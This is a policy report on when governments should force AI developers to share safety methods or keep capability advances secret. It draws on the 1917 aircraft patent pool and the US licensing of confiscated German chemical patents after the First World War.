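# Compelled sharing and compelled secrecy for AI techniques: when governments should force each

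## What governments could force AI developers to share or keep secret

A government can overrule an inventor's decision about who learns a new technique by compelling either sharing or secrecy. Compelled sharing is a legal duty, or an agreement made under threat of one, to let others use or learn the technique. Compelled secrecy is a legal duty not to disclose it, even if the inventor developed it privately with private money. The United States has long done both. In 1917 the federal government pushed feuding aircraft makers into licensing their patents to one another. During the Second World War it had competing firms exchange what they knew about making synthetic rubber and penicillin, while the Patent Office ordered thousands of inventors to keep their inventions secret. Since 1946 American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it.

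The case for sharing AI techniques applies to safety methods, while the case for secrecy applies to capability advances. A safety method makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. An example is a way of training a chatbot to reliably refuse to help anyone culture a dangerous virus. If a developer keeps that method private, it protects only the developer's own chatbot, and someone set on culturing the virus can turn to a competitor's. A capability advance lets an AI system do more, or do the same with less computing power, such as a training recipe that produces an equally good model on half the chips. If the developer publishes that recipe, everyone can use it, including rivals with weaker safeguards and people who want a model for harmful ends. Some techniques both improve safety and advance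 capabilities, which makes them hard to classify.

### Arguments for and against each power

The argument for forcing developers to share safety methods is that an attack made possible by a badly protected model would largely harm people who never bought anything from the company that built it. That company therefore has less reason to invest in protection than those people would want. A competitor that has already solved the problem has no commercial reason to help, and may even use its better protection as a selling point. A duty to share could bring weaker developers closer to the standard of the best with little more effort than it takes to explain the method.

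One objection is that inventors will invent less if they must hand over the results. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) narrows this objection. The law protects trade secrets partly to deter misappropriation, meaning theft or breach of confidence, and the paper treats this reason as irrelevant where the law itself requires the disclosure. That leaves the claim that secrecy promotes innovation by keeping free riders away. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) tests this claim against computer security, where companies also warned that openness would damage innovation. Openness spread anyway and does not appear to have crippled the industry. The comparison is encouraging but inconclusive, since an industry can survive and still invest less than it otherwise would have. The effect of forced sharing probably depends largely on why a developer builds a safeguard.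 A developer that needs the safeguard to avoid being taken to court over its own product will build it even if rivals get a copy, but one that hoped to win customers with it might not, unless somebody pays for it.

For capability advances, the first worry is theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the problem for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They note that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer that obtained two years' worth of a rival's techniques could match its own earlier results with roughly an eighth of the computing power. A thief who learns how a developer trained a model can apply the lesson to every later model, while copying the finished model's weights (the numbers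 it learned in training) yields only one working system. The thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers, so stolen techniques are far more useful to a large foreign laboratory than to a criminal gang.

Some techniques, which engineers apply after the main training run or while the model is answering, can reduce the resources needed for misuse. Many are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists racing between developers among the dangers of leaving AI to lightly regulated companies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and favour an international halt to frontier development. Publication can intensify a race by shrinking the leader's advantage, because a company only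 weeks ahead will find it hard to stop and test. Secrecy can also intensify a race if developers cannot see a rival's progress and assume the worst.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outside researchers cannot check a technique or build on it. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. A secrecy rule then would have held back much of the present industry and most research on making language models safe, because both rely on later inventions that build on the transformer.

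The benefit of forced secrecy depends on rediscovery time, which is how long it takes someone else to find a secret technique independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some AI techniques give their owners an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Forcing secrecy on a technique that three other laboratories will find within a month would achieve almost nothing. The researchers take no position on which techniques developers should share, and describe the choice between spreading and controlling general improvements as "highly contested".

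### Patents, trade secrets and know-how

What a government can compel depends on how the inventor protects the technique. A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in the United States generally twenty years from filing. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention publicly, so anyone can read about it but needs permission to use it. In *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, Keller (2026) writes that the patent system has rested on this exchange for more than two centuries, and points out that patent files now also serve as an enormous intelligence database.

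A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The owner can sue an employee who takes it to a competitor, but not a competitor who works it out independently. Know-how is the practical knowledge needed to make a technique work, such as which settings cause a training run to fail and how to respond. Much of it is never written down, though the law may protect it as a trade secret too. A company can hand over a document quickly, but passing on an engineer's judgement takes the engineer's time and cooperation.

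AI techniques exist in all of these forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as held in code, internal documents, messages and the heads of researchers and executives, often in several at once. Their study drew on twenty specialists, and workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

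Several leading developers patent very little. *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*, by the patent-tracking company IFI CLAIMS, counts 27 US applications by OpenAI in 2025, seven by Anthropic and four by Alibaba. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and the American developer xAI held no patents on their AI technology. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports the highest counts from the same data, with 682 applications by Samsung, 671 by Google and 585 by Microsoft. Google also builds frontier models, so the pattern has at least one large exception.

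The number of patents does not show what they cover. PatentVest, a patent advisory firm and so not a neutral party, reviewed OpenAI's portfolio and found no patents on model architecture, on methods of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) or on methods of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). If that is right, the techniques that matter most here are outside the patent system.

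A trade secret, unlike a patent, requires no publication. Wright, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, adds that it avoids the growing risk that a court will strike a software patent down as too abstract or too poorly described. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies competing for engineers have turned to trade secret lawsuits against rivals and former employees, which suggests that departing staff can take much of the value with them. xAI's owner, SpaceX, lists patents, trade secrets and confidentiality agreements together in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its sale of shares to the public. The filing warns investors that hackers or employees could still expose the secrets.

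Developers sometimes publish techniques they haven't patented. DeepSeek, for example, has described its models in detailed technical reports that anyone can read. If a developer has neither patented nor published a technique, a government that wants others to have it must obtain the secret, and often also needs help from the people who understand it.

### The legal instruments

American law already contains instruments that push in each direction. The table gives their usual form; terms vary from one statute to the next.

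| Instrument | Who must obey | What moves or stops moving | Who receives payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence: permission to use a patented invention, which the state grants without the owner's consent | The patent owner | The right to use the invention moves to others; know-how stays where it is | The owner, usually through a fee that an official or court sets |
| Patent pool: an arrangement in which patent owners license their patents to one another on set terms | The owners who join, sometimes under government pressure | Rights to use the pooled patents move among members, and sometimes to outsiders | Members, under the pool's terms; some pools charge nothing |
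| Disclosure duty | The developers that the law names | Information moves to the government, to competitors or to the public | Usually nobody, unless a court finds that the state has taken property |
| Secrecy order: a ban on disclosing the invention in a patent application | The applicant and others who know of the order | Publication stops, and so does the grant of the patent | The inventor may claim compensation from the government |
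| Classification | People with authorised access to government secrets; for nuclear information, potentially anyone | Information stops moving to people without clearance and a need to know | Usually nobody |
| Export control | Anyone who holds controlled goods or technology | Transfers to certain countries or foreign nationals stop without a licence | Nobody |

The evidence on patents shows some gaps in the table. Compulsory licences and patent pools remove legal obstacles, which helps competitors who already know how to build something but fear a lawsuit. However, they don't disclose secret techniques. A voluntary AI patent commons called SAIL already exists, and according to MLex, a regulatory news service, its nine members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have not joined. Even if a government forced OpenAI to join, the other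 members might learn little about how to train a model safely.

The secrecy instruments have a similar weakness. A government can issue a secrecy order only when a company applies for a patent, so it has few chances to impose one on a company that files seven applications a year. Classification ordinarily covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception is Restricted Data, the American legal category of nuclear information that is secret whoever produced it. Export controls bind private firms but have traditionally exempted published information. A ban on disclosure also does not stop spies. For protection against the most capable states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might be unable to arrange some of these measures without government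 help. To keep AI techniques secret, a government would have to regulate how laboratories work as well as what they publish.

### Telling the government, competitors or the public

The effects of a disclosure duty depend on who receives the information. Disclosure to the government lets officials check whether a safeguard works, and the technique can remain a trade secret if they keep it confidential, but this alone doesn't help the users of other companies' models. Disclosure to competitors can do the most good because they can use the method in their own AI systems, but the inventor loses any commercial lead and its engineers may have to spend time teaching rivals. Disclosure to the public lets independent researchers and journalists examine the method, but it also informs attackers. Someone who knows exactly how a filter recognises a dangerous request can more easily word one that slips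 through. For safety methods of that kind, confidential sharing among developers may protect more people than publication would.

The choice of audience also affects what a government might owe the developer, because publication permanently ends a trade secret. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that courts usually weigh the economic damage to the owner, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information private when investing in it. The decision in *Monsanto* depended largely on expectations. The company had a claim for data it submitted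 while a statute promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after Congress withdrew that promise.

xAI is now using this argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal court refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found the property claim too abstract. The dispute had reached a federal appeals court by July, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supporting greater transparency. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary gives away any real secret, but accepts that disclosure to regulators alone might meet some of the public's need. Other laws avoid the fight: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which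 make large developers disclose how they guard against catastrophes, exempt trade secrets. That exemption leaves out much of what a competitor would need in order to copy a safety method.

Hattingh argues that legislators have an opportunity now, before AI companies can claim settled expectations of secrecy. A government that expects to want safety methods later would do better to announce the duty to share them before developers invest, or else budget for compensation.

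### Four questions for the historical cases

The historical record can help with these choices only if the comparisons are specific. Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. **What exactly did the government compel?** Permission to use a patent, delivery of a document and the loan of an engineer are different things, and accounts of "shared technology" often blur them.
2. **Did the measure achieve its aim?** More aircraft or cheaper penicillin would count as success for a sharing rule only if the rule caused them, and wartime governments were also spending heavily on factories and guaranteed orders. For a secrecy rule, the test is whether rivals got the technique later than they otherwise would have.
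3. **What did it do to later invention?** Patent counts give a partial answer, since a firm that expects to lose its patents may keep inventing and simply stop filing.
4. **What would have to be true for it to carry over to AI?** A patent pool carries over only if patents are the obstacle. A wartime exchange of know-how carries over only if the government has something comparable to offer or threaten, as it did when it was the main customer. Secrecy carries over only if few people hold the technique and its rediscovery time is long enough to be worth the cost.

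## The American aircraft patent pool of 1917

In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War, the country's main aircraft manufacturers agreed to license their patents to one another for a fixed fee per aircraft. The federal government had proposed the arrangement and had obtained the power to force a sale of the most important patents if their owners refused. Writers on patent policy have cited the episode ever since as proof that a government must sometimes break a deadlock among inventors, but some recent scholars doubt that there was a deadlock.

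### The Wright patent

A pilot keeps an aircraft level by getting more lift from one wing than from the other. Orville and Wilbur Wright did this by twisting the wings in opposite directions, but their 1906 patent claimed any system for moving the wings' outer edges in opposite directions. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss instead used ailerons, hinged flaps on the wings. The Wrights sued him in 1909, arguing that their patent covered flaps too, and in January 1914 a federal appeals court agreed.

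*Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) describes how little the ruling settled. Curtiss turned to W. Benton Crisp, the lawyer who had defended Henry Ford against a patent on the automobile. On Crisp's advice, Curtiss slightly changed how his ailerons worked, so the Wright company had to start a new suit. Orville Wright, whose brother had died in 1912, then sold his stake in the company.

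The successor company, Wright-Martin, had paid more than $1 million for the patent and wanted to recover the money. In December 1916 it demanded 5 per cent of the price of every aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each manufacturer, according to *Model Research* (Roland, 1985), a history of the government's aeronautics committee. A workshop that built five aircraft a year would have owed at least $2,000 on each. Curtiss, who had his own patent by then, was also asking for royalties.

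### How the government got its agreement

In January 1917 the acting secretary of war and the acting secretary of the navy, Franklin D. Roosevelt, asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) to resolve the patent problem. NACA was a small federal body of officers, officials and scientists. One member suggested asking Congress for a compulsory licence, but on 1 February the committee resolved to recommend that the government buy the basic patents. Wright-Martin was willing to sell, but at a meeting with the company somebody suggested a cross-licensing agreement like the one carmakers already had.

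Charles Walcott, who headed NACA's executive committee, first secured bargaining leverage. He asked President Wilson for $1 million to acquire aircraft patents by purchase or condemnation (compulsory purchase), and Congress provided it in early March. Wright-Martin had paid at least that much for its one patent, so the company had reason to fear a forced sale.

On 22 March Walcott told the manufacturers that he regarded legal action as a last resort, and the meeting discussed a plan for each of them to pay $200 per aircraft. The United States then declared war. French and British missions arrived and spoke of a tenfold increase in planned output, so a fee per aircraft could bring the patent owners far more than anyone had expected, and the manufacturers' talks over exact terms broke down. NACA put Crisp and a Wright-Martin lawyer on its patents subcommittee, resolved to cap the royalties,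 and had a new text of the agreement by 12 July. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which would run the pool, was formed on 24 July, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper for the Business History Conference.

The government could also reward companies for joining, because the military accounted for 94 per cent of American aircraft sales in 1917 and almost all of them in 1918. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history on a website about the Wright brothers, reports that Wright-Martin and Curtiss accepted the pool in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Joining was legally voluntary, but a patent owner who refused risked losing both the patent and the only large customer, which makes this a case of compelled sharing.

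### The terms

A manufacturer paid $1,000 to join and $200 for each aircraft it built. The payments on a run of 1,000 aircraft can be calculated from Bittlingmayer's breakdown of the fee.

| Recipient | Per aircraft | On 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wright-Martin | $135 | $135,000 |
| Curtiss | $40 | $40,000 |
| The association | $25 | $25,000 |
| Total | $200 | $200,000 |

Wright-Martin's share ran until the company had collected $2 million or its patent expired in 1923, whichever came first. Curtiss's share would then rise from $40 to $175 per aircraft, until Curtiss too had collected $2 million or its patent expired in 1933. At $135 per aircraft, Wright-Martin would reach $2 million after about 14,800 aircraft. American factories built more than 14,000 in 1918 alone, so the company could have collected nearly the full amount that year at the original rate. In April 1918, after the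 secretary of the navy had again mentioned condemnation, the government got the royalties to Wright-Martin and Curtiss cut by half, from a combined $175 per aircraft to $87.50.

In return for the fee, each member could use every aircraft patent that any other member owned or later obtained. The pool covered 130 patents in 1917. It was open to any "responsible" manufacturer, and members could license their patents to outsiders on terms no better than their own. A member could leave, but the patents it had contributed stayed in the pool. The agreement did not cover engines or instruments.

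New patents normally earned nothing. An inventor could claim a royalty only if the invention did something not known before, made a known but unused idea commercially practical for the first time, departed radically from earlier practice, or had cost enough to develop or buy to justify a payment. Three arbitrators decided whether a patent qualified and what it was worth. The association's board appointed one, the claimant appointed another, and those two chose the third. Nobody could appeal to a court. Between 1929 and 1935, members took 159 of the 750 patents then in the pool to arbitration. The arbitrators awarded payment for 51 and refused it for 87, with the rest apparently undecided. Royalties up to 1933 totaled $4.36 million, of which Wright-Martin and Curtiss received $2 million each and all other inventors together received $360,000.

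The 1917 agreement also let the government take one company's aircraft design and have another company build it. The designer received 1 per cent of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for any one model. An order for 1,000 aircraft would reach that ceiling at a price of only $5,000 each, so the designer would receive at most $50 per aircraft. The members later dropped this provision.

Bittlingmayer explains why companies might accept such terms even without a threat. A firm gains by joining a royalty-free pool if free use of its rivals' patents is worth more to it than the royalties it gives up. Suppose that, when firms charge each other, a patent's owner collects three eighths of its value to other firms as royalties, the users keep three eighths, and the remaining quarter is lost because the price deters some users. A firm that joins the pool gives up three eighths of what its own patents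 are worth to its rivals, and gains the five eighths of the value of their patents that it was not getting before. It comes out ahead if its rivals' patents are worth more than 60 per cent as much to it as its own are to them.

Most manufacturers could meet that condition, but the owners of the two strongest patents could not, and Bittlingmayer thinks this is why the others had to pay them. The pool included future patents for a related reason. If members had been free to keep new inventions out, every firm with a good one would have held it back while still using everyone else's, and the agreement would have failed. An AI developer whose safety methods were much better than its competitors' would similarly gain little from a free exchange, and would need payment or pressure to join one.

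### The government's own right to use patents

The government could have had its aircraft built without a pool. Until 1910, an inventor whose patent the government used without permission usually had no remedy, because it could not be sued without its consent. An act of that year let patent owners claim money in the Court of Claims, a federal court for cases against the government. In 1914 an appeals court read the act as protecting government contractors too, so a patent owner could not stop a company from filling a military order. *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) describes the result as in effect a compulsory licence, with a price that a court would set after long and expensive proceedings.

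Contractors could not fully rely on this protection. The Supreme Court held in March 1918 that patent owners could still sue them, and Congress had to restore the protection that July. Government contracts also usually required the manufacturer to repay the government whatever the Court of Claims awarded a patent owner. If the contracts offered in early 1917 contained that clause, a small company had good reason to hesitate, because it might owe an unknown sum years after spending the money it received for the aircraft.

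Patent owners also complained of delay. In *Esnault-Pelterie v. United States*, the Court of Claims found that the government's aircraft infringed a patent on the single control lever and that the government owed the inventor compensation. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in December 1936, and the lower court had to issue another before anyone could settle the amount. The pool's members also had to sue, because the government failed to pay the reduced royalty it had promised on aircraft that it built itself or ordered from companies outside the association. They won in the Court of Claims in 1933.

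This power still exists in American law and would apply to AI. A federal agency can use a patented AI technique, or have a contractor use it on the agency's behalf, and leave the owner to claim payment. The power does not allow the agency to pass the technique to companies for their private business, or to obtain anything an inventor has kept secret.

### Was there a hold-up?

Economists call it hold-up when a patent owner threatens to stop production to extract more than the invention is worth. On the usual account, the owners of the Wright patent did this to the whole American aircraft industry until the government stepped in. In Roland's version, lawsuits and threats of lawsuits had frightened many manufacturers out of the business, royalties were making aircraft too expensive, and the demand of December 1916 turned these problems into a crisis. Bittlingmayer also reports that some firms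 were reluctant to accept government contracts because they feared being sued.

Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject this account entirely. They argue that officials invented the hold-up to get patents cheaply, and that the government used its position as the dominant buyer to force royalties down. Their summary for a general audience, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), adds that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely. According to the summary, the pool paid the owner of the Wright patent a 1 per cent royalty, while Congress treated 5 per cent as fair for an enemy-owned patent.

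Barnett, a law professor, checked almost all of the primary sources behind their case and largely agrees with it. The first court order against Curtiss, in January 1910, had little effect because Curtiss posted a bond and the appeals court suspended the order in June. While the suit went on, at least 23 new aircraft manufacturers entered the industry in 1909, 52 in 1910 and 64 in 1911. The Wright company left most users of its technology alone and let people experiment with it for free. Between 1909 and 1917 Curtiss sold 232 aircraft to the American military and Wright sold 26, which would be odd if the Wright patent controlled the market. The two companies tried to end the dispute by merging in 1916, but gave up because they feared antitrust law.

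These figures weaken the usual account but do not refute it. The number of new manufacturers fell every year after 1911, to 19 in 1914. Litigation, the many crashes or the shortage of customers could have caused that decline. The protection for government contractors did not cover sales to private buyers, and the military accounted for only 31 per cent of aircraft sales in 1914, 15 per cent in 1915 and 35 per cent in 1916. Katznelson and Howells also state in their summary that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing after winning their suit. That is true in practice, but Barnett's chronology includes a permanent injunction in January 1914, which Curtiss avoided by changing his design.

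The effect of the demand for 5 per cent is the hardest to judge because the demand came so late. Congress passed the condemnation law within about three months, so the industry's growth before 1916 cannot show how the demand would have affected it. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) defends the older account against Katznelson and Howells. Both sides wrote with current disputes over patent reform in mind.

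Low military spending explains America's backwardness in aviation better than patents do. From 1908 to 1913, Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation and Russia spent $12 million, while the United States spent $430,000. The US Army ordered 59 aircraft in the eight years before 1916, so even a manufacturer with no patent worries would have had almost no buyers.

Even Bittlingmayer, who thinks the pool was a sensible arrangement, attributes its modest royalties to the threat of government action. Wright-Martin had been asking for $1,000 per aircraft, and some manufacturers had paid it. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have brought the company $1 million, against $135,000 under the pool. An opening demand is weak evidence of what a patent is worth, but Barnett rightly observes that the government could wait for the litigation to end and the patent owners could not. The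 patents probably caused real trouble, mostly for small firms and mostly in the last months before the war, and the government used the emergency to settle the matter at a price it liked.

### What followed

American output rose from a few hundred aircraft a year to more than 14,000 in 1918, but little of that increase was due to the pool. Congress was appropriating unprecedented sums for aircraft, and the military's aviation force grew from 311 people in 1916 to 195,023 in 1918. After the war ended and the money stopped, output fell to 263 aircraft in 1922, although the pool was still running and the patent dispute was over.

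Few of the new aircraft reached the fighting. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers* (2015) quotes the historian Tom Crouch, who writes that American combat airmen flew European designs, almost all built in Europe. The exceptions were naval crews who hunted submarines in Curtiss flying boats. Most of the army's fighters were French. Crouch, like Barnett, finds little solid evidence that the patent suits had seriously harmed American aviation.

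The pool's effect on later invention is harder to determine. Katznelson and Howells note that patenting declined and sales barely grew for a decade after 1917, and suggest that low royalties may have discouraged inventors. But the collapse of military orders would have had much the same effect, and they present their explanation as a hypothesis for others to test. Hanlon and Jaworski (2019), in *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry*, find that giving companies stronger rights in their airframe designs after 1926 increased innovation in airframes but slowed it in engines.

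The pool did not stop long-term progress. Typical airliners cruised at under 200 miles an hour in the 1930s and more than 500 in the 1960s, while the agreement remained in force. Companies could still win customers with a better aircraft, even if rivals could use the patents in it. The government was also paying for much of the research, so aircraft are a poor test of what happens when inventors depend on royalties alone.

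Within weeks, in August 1917, the Aeronautical Society of America telegraphed President Wilson that the agreement looked like an "aircraft trust", meaning a cartel. The Justice Department reviewed and cleared the pool in October. A commission under Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, cleared it again, as did a congressional committee in the 1920s and a presidential commission in 1935. The association's own representative counted at least twenty investigations by that year. None proved that the pool was a cartel, but Roland adds that even its keenest defenders could not deny that it favoured large established companies over lone inventors. An inventor who built no aircraft had little use for access to other people's patents, and faced a group of buyers who already shared most of what they needed.

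In 1972 the Justice Department changed its mind and sued the association and twenty companies, including Boeing, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, arguing that firms compete less hard in research when they must share the results. Bittlingmayer found the charge unconvincing. Of 1,548 American aerospace patents issued from 1968 to 1972, only 121, or about 8 per cent, belonged to the pool. This shows that most aerospace invention was happening outside the pool, though the pool could still have done harm in a few fields, since a small number of patents can matter a great deal.

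Accounts of the pool's end give different dates. SNAC's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association* (2016), an archive's description of the association's papers, dates the lawsuit to 1965 and the association's dissolution to 1977. The court's case number places the suit in 1972, and the parties signed a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, in 1975. The pool therefore ended in 1975, and the association closed two years later. The government had pressed the industry into sharing patents, then sued it for doing so 55 years later. AI companies asked to cooperate on safety would want firmer assurances about antitrust law than the aircraft makers received.

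### Permission without skill

The pool let manufacturers use one another's inventions but didn't require anyone to share know-how. A patent describes an invention, but manufacturers also needed trained workers and production lines. In November 1917, four months after the pool began, the physicist Joseph Ames, a member of NACA and a director of the new association, toured the American aircraft effort. He came away depressed by the shortage of aircraft, mechanics and flying instructors, and he blamed officials who insisted that everything must be made in America. The people with recent experience of building combat aircraft were mostly in Europe, and an agreement among American patent owners could not give American manufacturers that experience.

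Engines were outside the pool, and in 1916 the United States had no satisfactory American aircraft engine. NACA brought manufacturers and military officers together, and they agreed to work out specifications and production methods in a joint committee. Roland credits the cooperation that began there with the Liberty engine, which American factories went on to build in large numbers. The engineers who took part had to explain to one another what they knew. Patents can leave out much of this knowledge, as American companies found after the war when they licensed seized German chemical patents.

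Patents are seldom the main obstacle to sharing AI safety methods, since developers such as OpenAI seem to have patented few of them. If one developer built a filter that reliably blocked requests for help with culturing a virus, a second developer would want the examples used to train it, the mistakes the first developer's engineers learned to avoid, and some of those engineers' time. A patent pool like the one from 1917 would supply none of these. It might still be useful if a patent owner began suing over a widely used safeguard. Arbitrators like those in the 1917 pool could also reward an important invention without letting its owner block everyone else from using it.

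The government's method of bargaining applies better to AI than the patent pool does. By promising large orders and threatening compulsory purchase, with money already set aside for it, the government took about six months to end a dispute that the courts had not settled in almost eight years. But it was then buying nearly every aircraft that American companies sold. Leading AI developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so losing government contracts would hurt them much less. A government that wanted their engineers' help would need a different incentive or threat.

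## German patents licensed to American firms after World War I

The United States confiscated German companies' American patents during the First World War, and from 1919 American firms could use them for a modest fee. The German companies had no say in the terms, whereas the aircraft manufacturers could negotiate the terms on which they shared their patents. Economists have since compared patent records from before and after the seizure, so this case gives better evidence than the aircraft pool on whether compulsory licences help or harm later invention.

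### How the United States took the patents

Before the war, American firms were far behind German ones in synthetic organic chemistry, which supplied most modern dyes and many drugs. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) reports that German firms received 70 per cent of the US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. During the war, the British naval blockade cut off German exports, and the last shipment of German dyes reached the United States in March 1915. Germany had supplied 90 per cent of America's indigo, the blue dye used in navy uniforms. The price of indigo rose from 20 cents a pound in 1914 to nearly 70 cents in 1917.

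Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917. At first the act let American firms use enemy-owned patents only where this helped the war effort. An amendment in March 1918 allowed the Alien Property Custodian, the official who held enemy property in trust, to sell it as if he were its owner. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress extended the confiscation to all enemy-owned patents. Its motives were partly punitive. The custodian argued in his report that Germany might fight again if it kept its foreign markets.

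The chemical patents went to the Chemical Foundation, a private corporation formed in 1919 to hold and license them. Any genuine American individual or company could obtain a licence on the same terms. The licences were non-exclusive, so no licensee could keep competitors out, and each carried a royalty below the market rate. The foundation collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, about a third of what Wright-Martin alone received from the aircraft pool. The federal government sued the foundation over the sale of the patents and lost. Steen (2001), in *Patents, patriotism, and skilled in the art*, dates the case to 1923–1926.

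*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) reports that American authorities confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and that American firms licensed 1,246 of them. Bayer had owned 551 of the licensed patents and BASF 308. Nearly three quarters of the confiscated patents were not licensed, even at low royalties. Moser and Voena counted only 727 patents, licensed to 326 firms, so the two studies measure licensing somewhat differently.

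### The effect on American inventors

Moser and Voena estimated the effect of the licences by comparing changes in American patenting across two groups of technologies, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Comparing total American chemical patents before and after 1918 would not separate this effect from those of better scientific training and new tariffs, which were also encouraging chemical invention. They collected 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 broad classes of chemistry, which the Patent Office divides into 7,248 narrow subclasses. American firms had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of these subclasses. The estimated effect is any rise in patenting by Americans in those 336 subclasses beyond the rise in the other 6,912.

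This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the licences. Nobody can observe that, but Moser and Voena found no systematic difference between the groups' trends before 1919.

After 1918, American inventors obtained an extra 0.151 patents a year in each licensed subclass, an increase of nearly 25 per cent on the average of 0.619 per subclass. Other versions of the test gave higher or lower figures, and the study's summary estimate is about 20 per cent. An extra 0.151 patents in each of the 336 licensed subclasses comes to roughly 51 a year, but the true number is lower because patents listed under several subclasses were counted once in each. The effect was larger where firms had licensed more patents or newer ones.

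In one check, Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main subclass. The increase shrank to 8 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance, but the effect of each additional licence remained statistically significant. The evidence for some increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

The increase also came late, first becoming statistically significant in patents granted in 1927 and reaching full strength from 1931. Because a patent took about three years to grant, inventors filed the first of these applications around 1924 and the main wave from about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences. Moser and Voena think American firms had to learn to make the German products before they could improve on them.

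### Tariffs, war demand and other explanations

Tariffs are an alternative explanation. Congress raised duties on chemical imports to nearly 30 per cent in 1922 and 36 per cent in 1930. The duties protected chemicals in licensed and unlicensed subclasses alike, so a general boost from them would not affect the comparison between the two. Tariffs could still distort the comparison if protection mattered most where German firms had been strongest, since American firms tended to take licences in those areas.

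Moser and Voena used the patents of foreign inventors to test for this. In the licensed subclasses, German inventors' US patents fell from 103 in 1911 to two in 1919, but were back at 103 in 1930, so German competitors had returned before the American increase reached its peak. Like the Americans, French chemists were behind the Germans and could have gained from their absence, but the act gave them no licences. Their US patents did not increase in the licensed subclasses. Compared with all other non-German inventors, Americans still gained an extra 0.087 patents a year in each licensed subclass, a little over half the main estimate.

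Wartime demand could also have caused the growth in American invention. Indigo allowed a test of this because the shortage affected the whole indigo trade. Among patents that mentioned indigo, each additional licence in a subclass was associated with 0.027 more American patents a year, compared with an average of 0.04 per subclass. Demand for indigo alone cannot easily explain why invention grew faster in subclasses with more licences.

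American firms also chose which patents to license, and might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. The records suggest that they mostly chose fields where they were weak. Americans had produced about half of the earlier patents in the licensed subclasses, against 85 per cent in all subclasses where confiscated patents were available. Moser and Voena then repeated the analysis with every available patent, licensed or not. American firms' preferences could not affect how many patents were available, because the custodian had taken everything. Each available patent was still associated with about 9 per cent more American patenting.

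This kind of comparison can still mislead if researchers change fields. If a company moved ten chemists from an unlicensed field to a licensed one, the method would count both the licensed field's gain and the unlicensed field's loss as an effect of licensing. Skills learned from one German patent would also have helped with neighbouring technologies in the comparison group, which probably biases the result in the other direction. The net bias is unclear.

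Records from Du Pont, a large American chemical company, support the idea that firms learned by making the products. Each licence Du Pont held was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year in that subclass, compared with 0.014 more for each licence held by another firm. Du Pont may have picked licences that suited research it already planned, so Moser and Voena treat this as a description, not proof of cause.

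### The effect on German inventors

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, found that German firms whose inventions the United States had licensed increased their own invention by 30 per cent, as measured by German patents. The licences could instead have discouraged the Germans while helping American inventors, and drug companies still make this argument when governments license their patents.

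Their 2015 draft gives the underlying figures for German inventors' successful patent applications in 212 fields of chemistry, which show how the comparison works.

| German chemical fields | Patents per field per year, 1900–1918 | Patents per field per year, 1919–1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 fields with licensed patents | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| 111 fields without licensed patents | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

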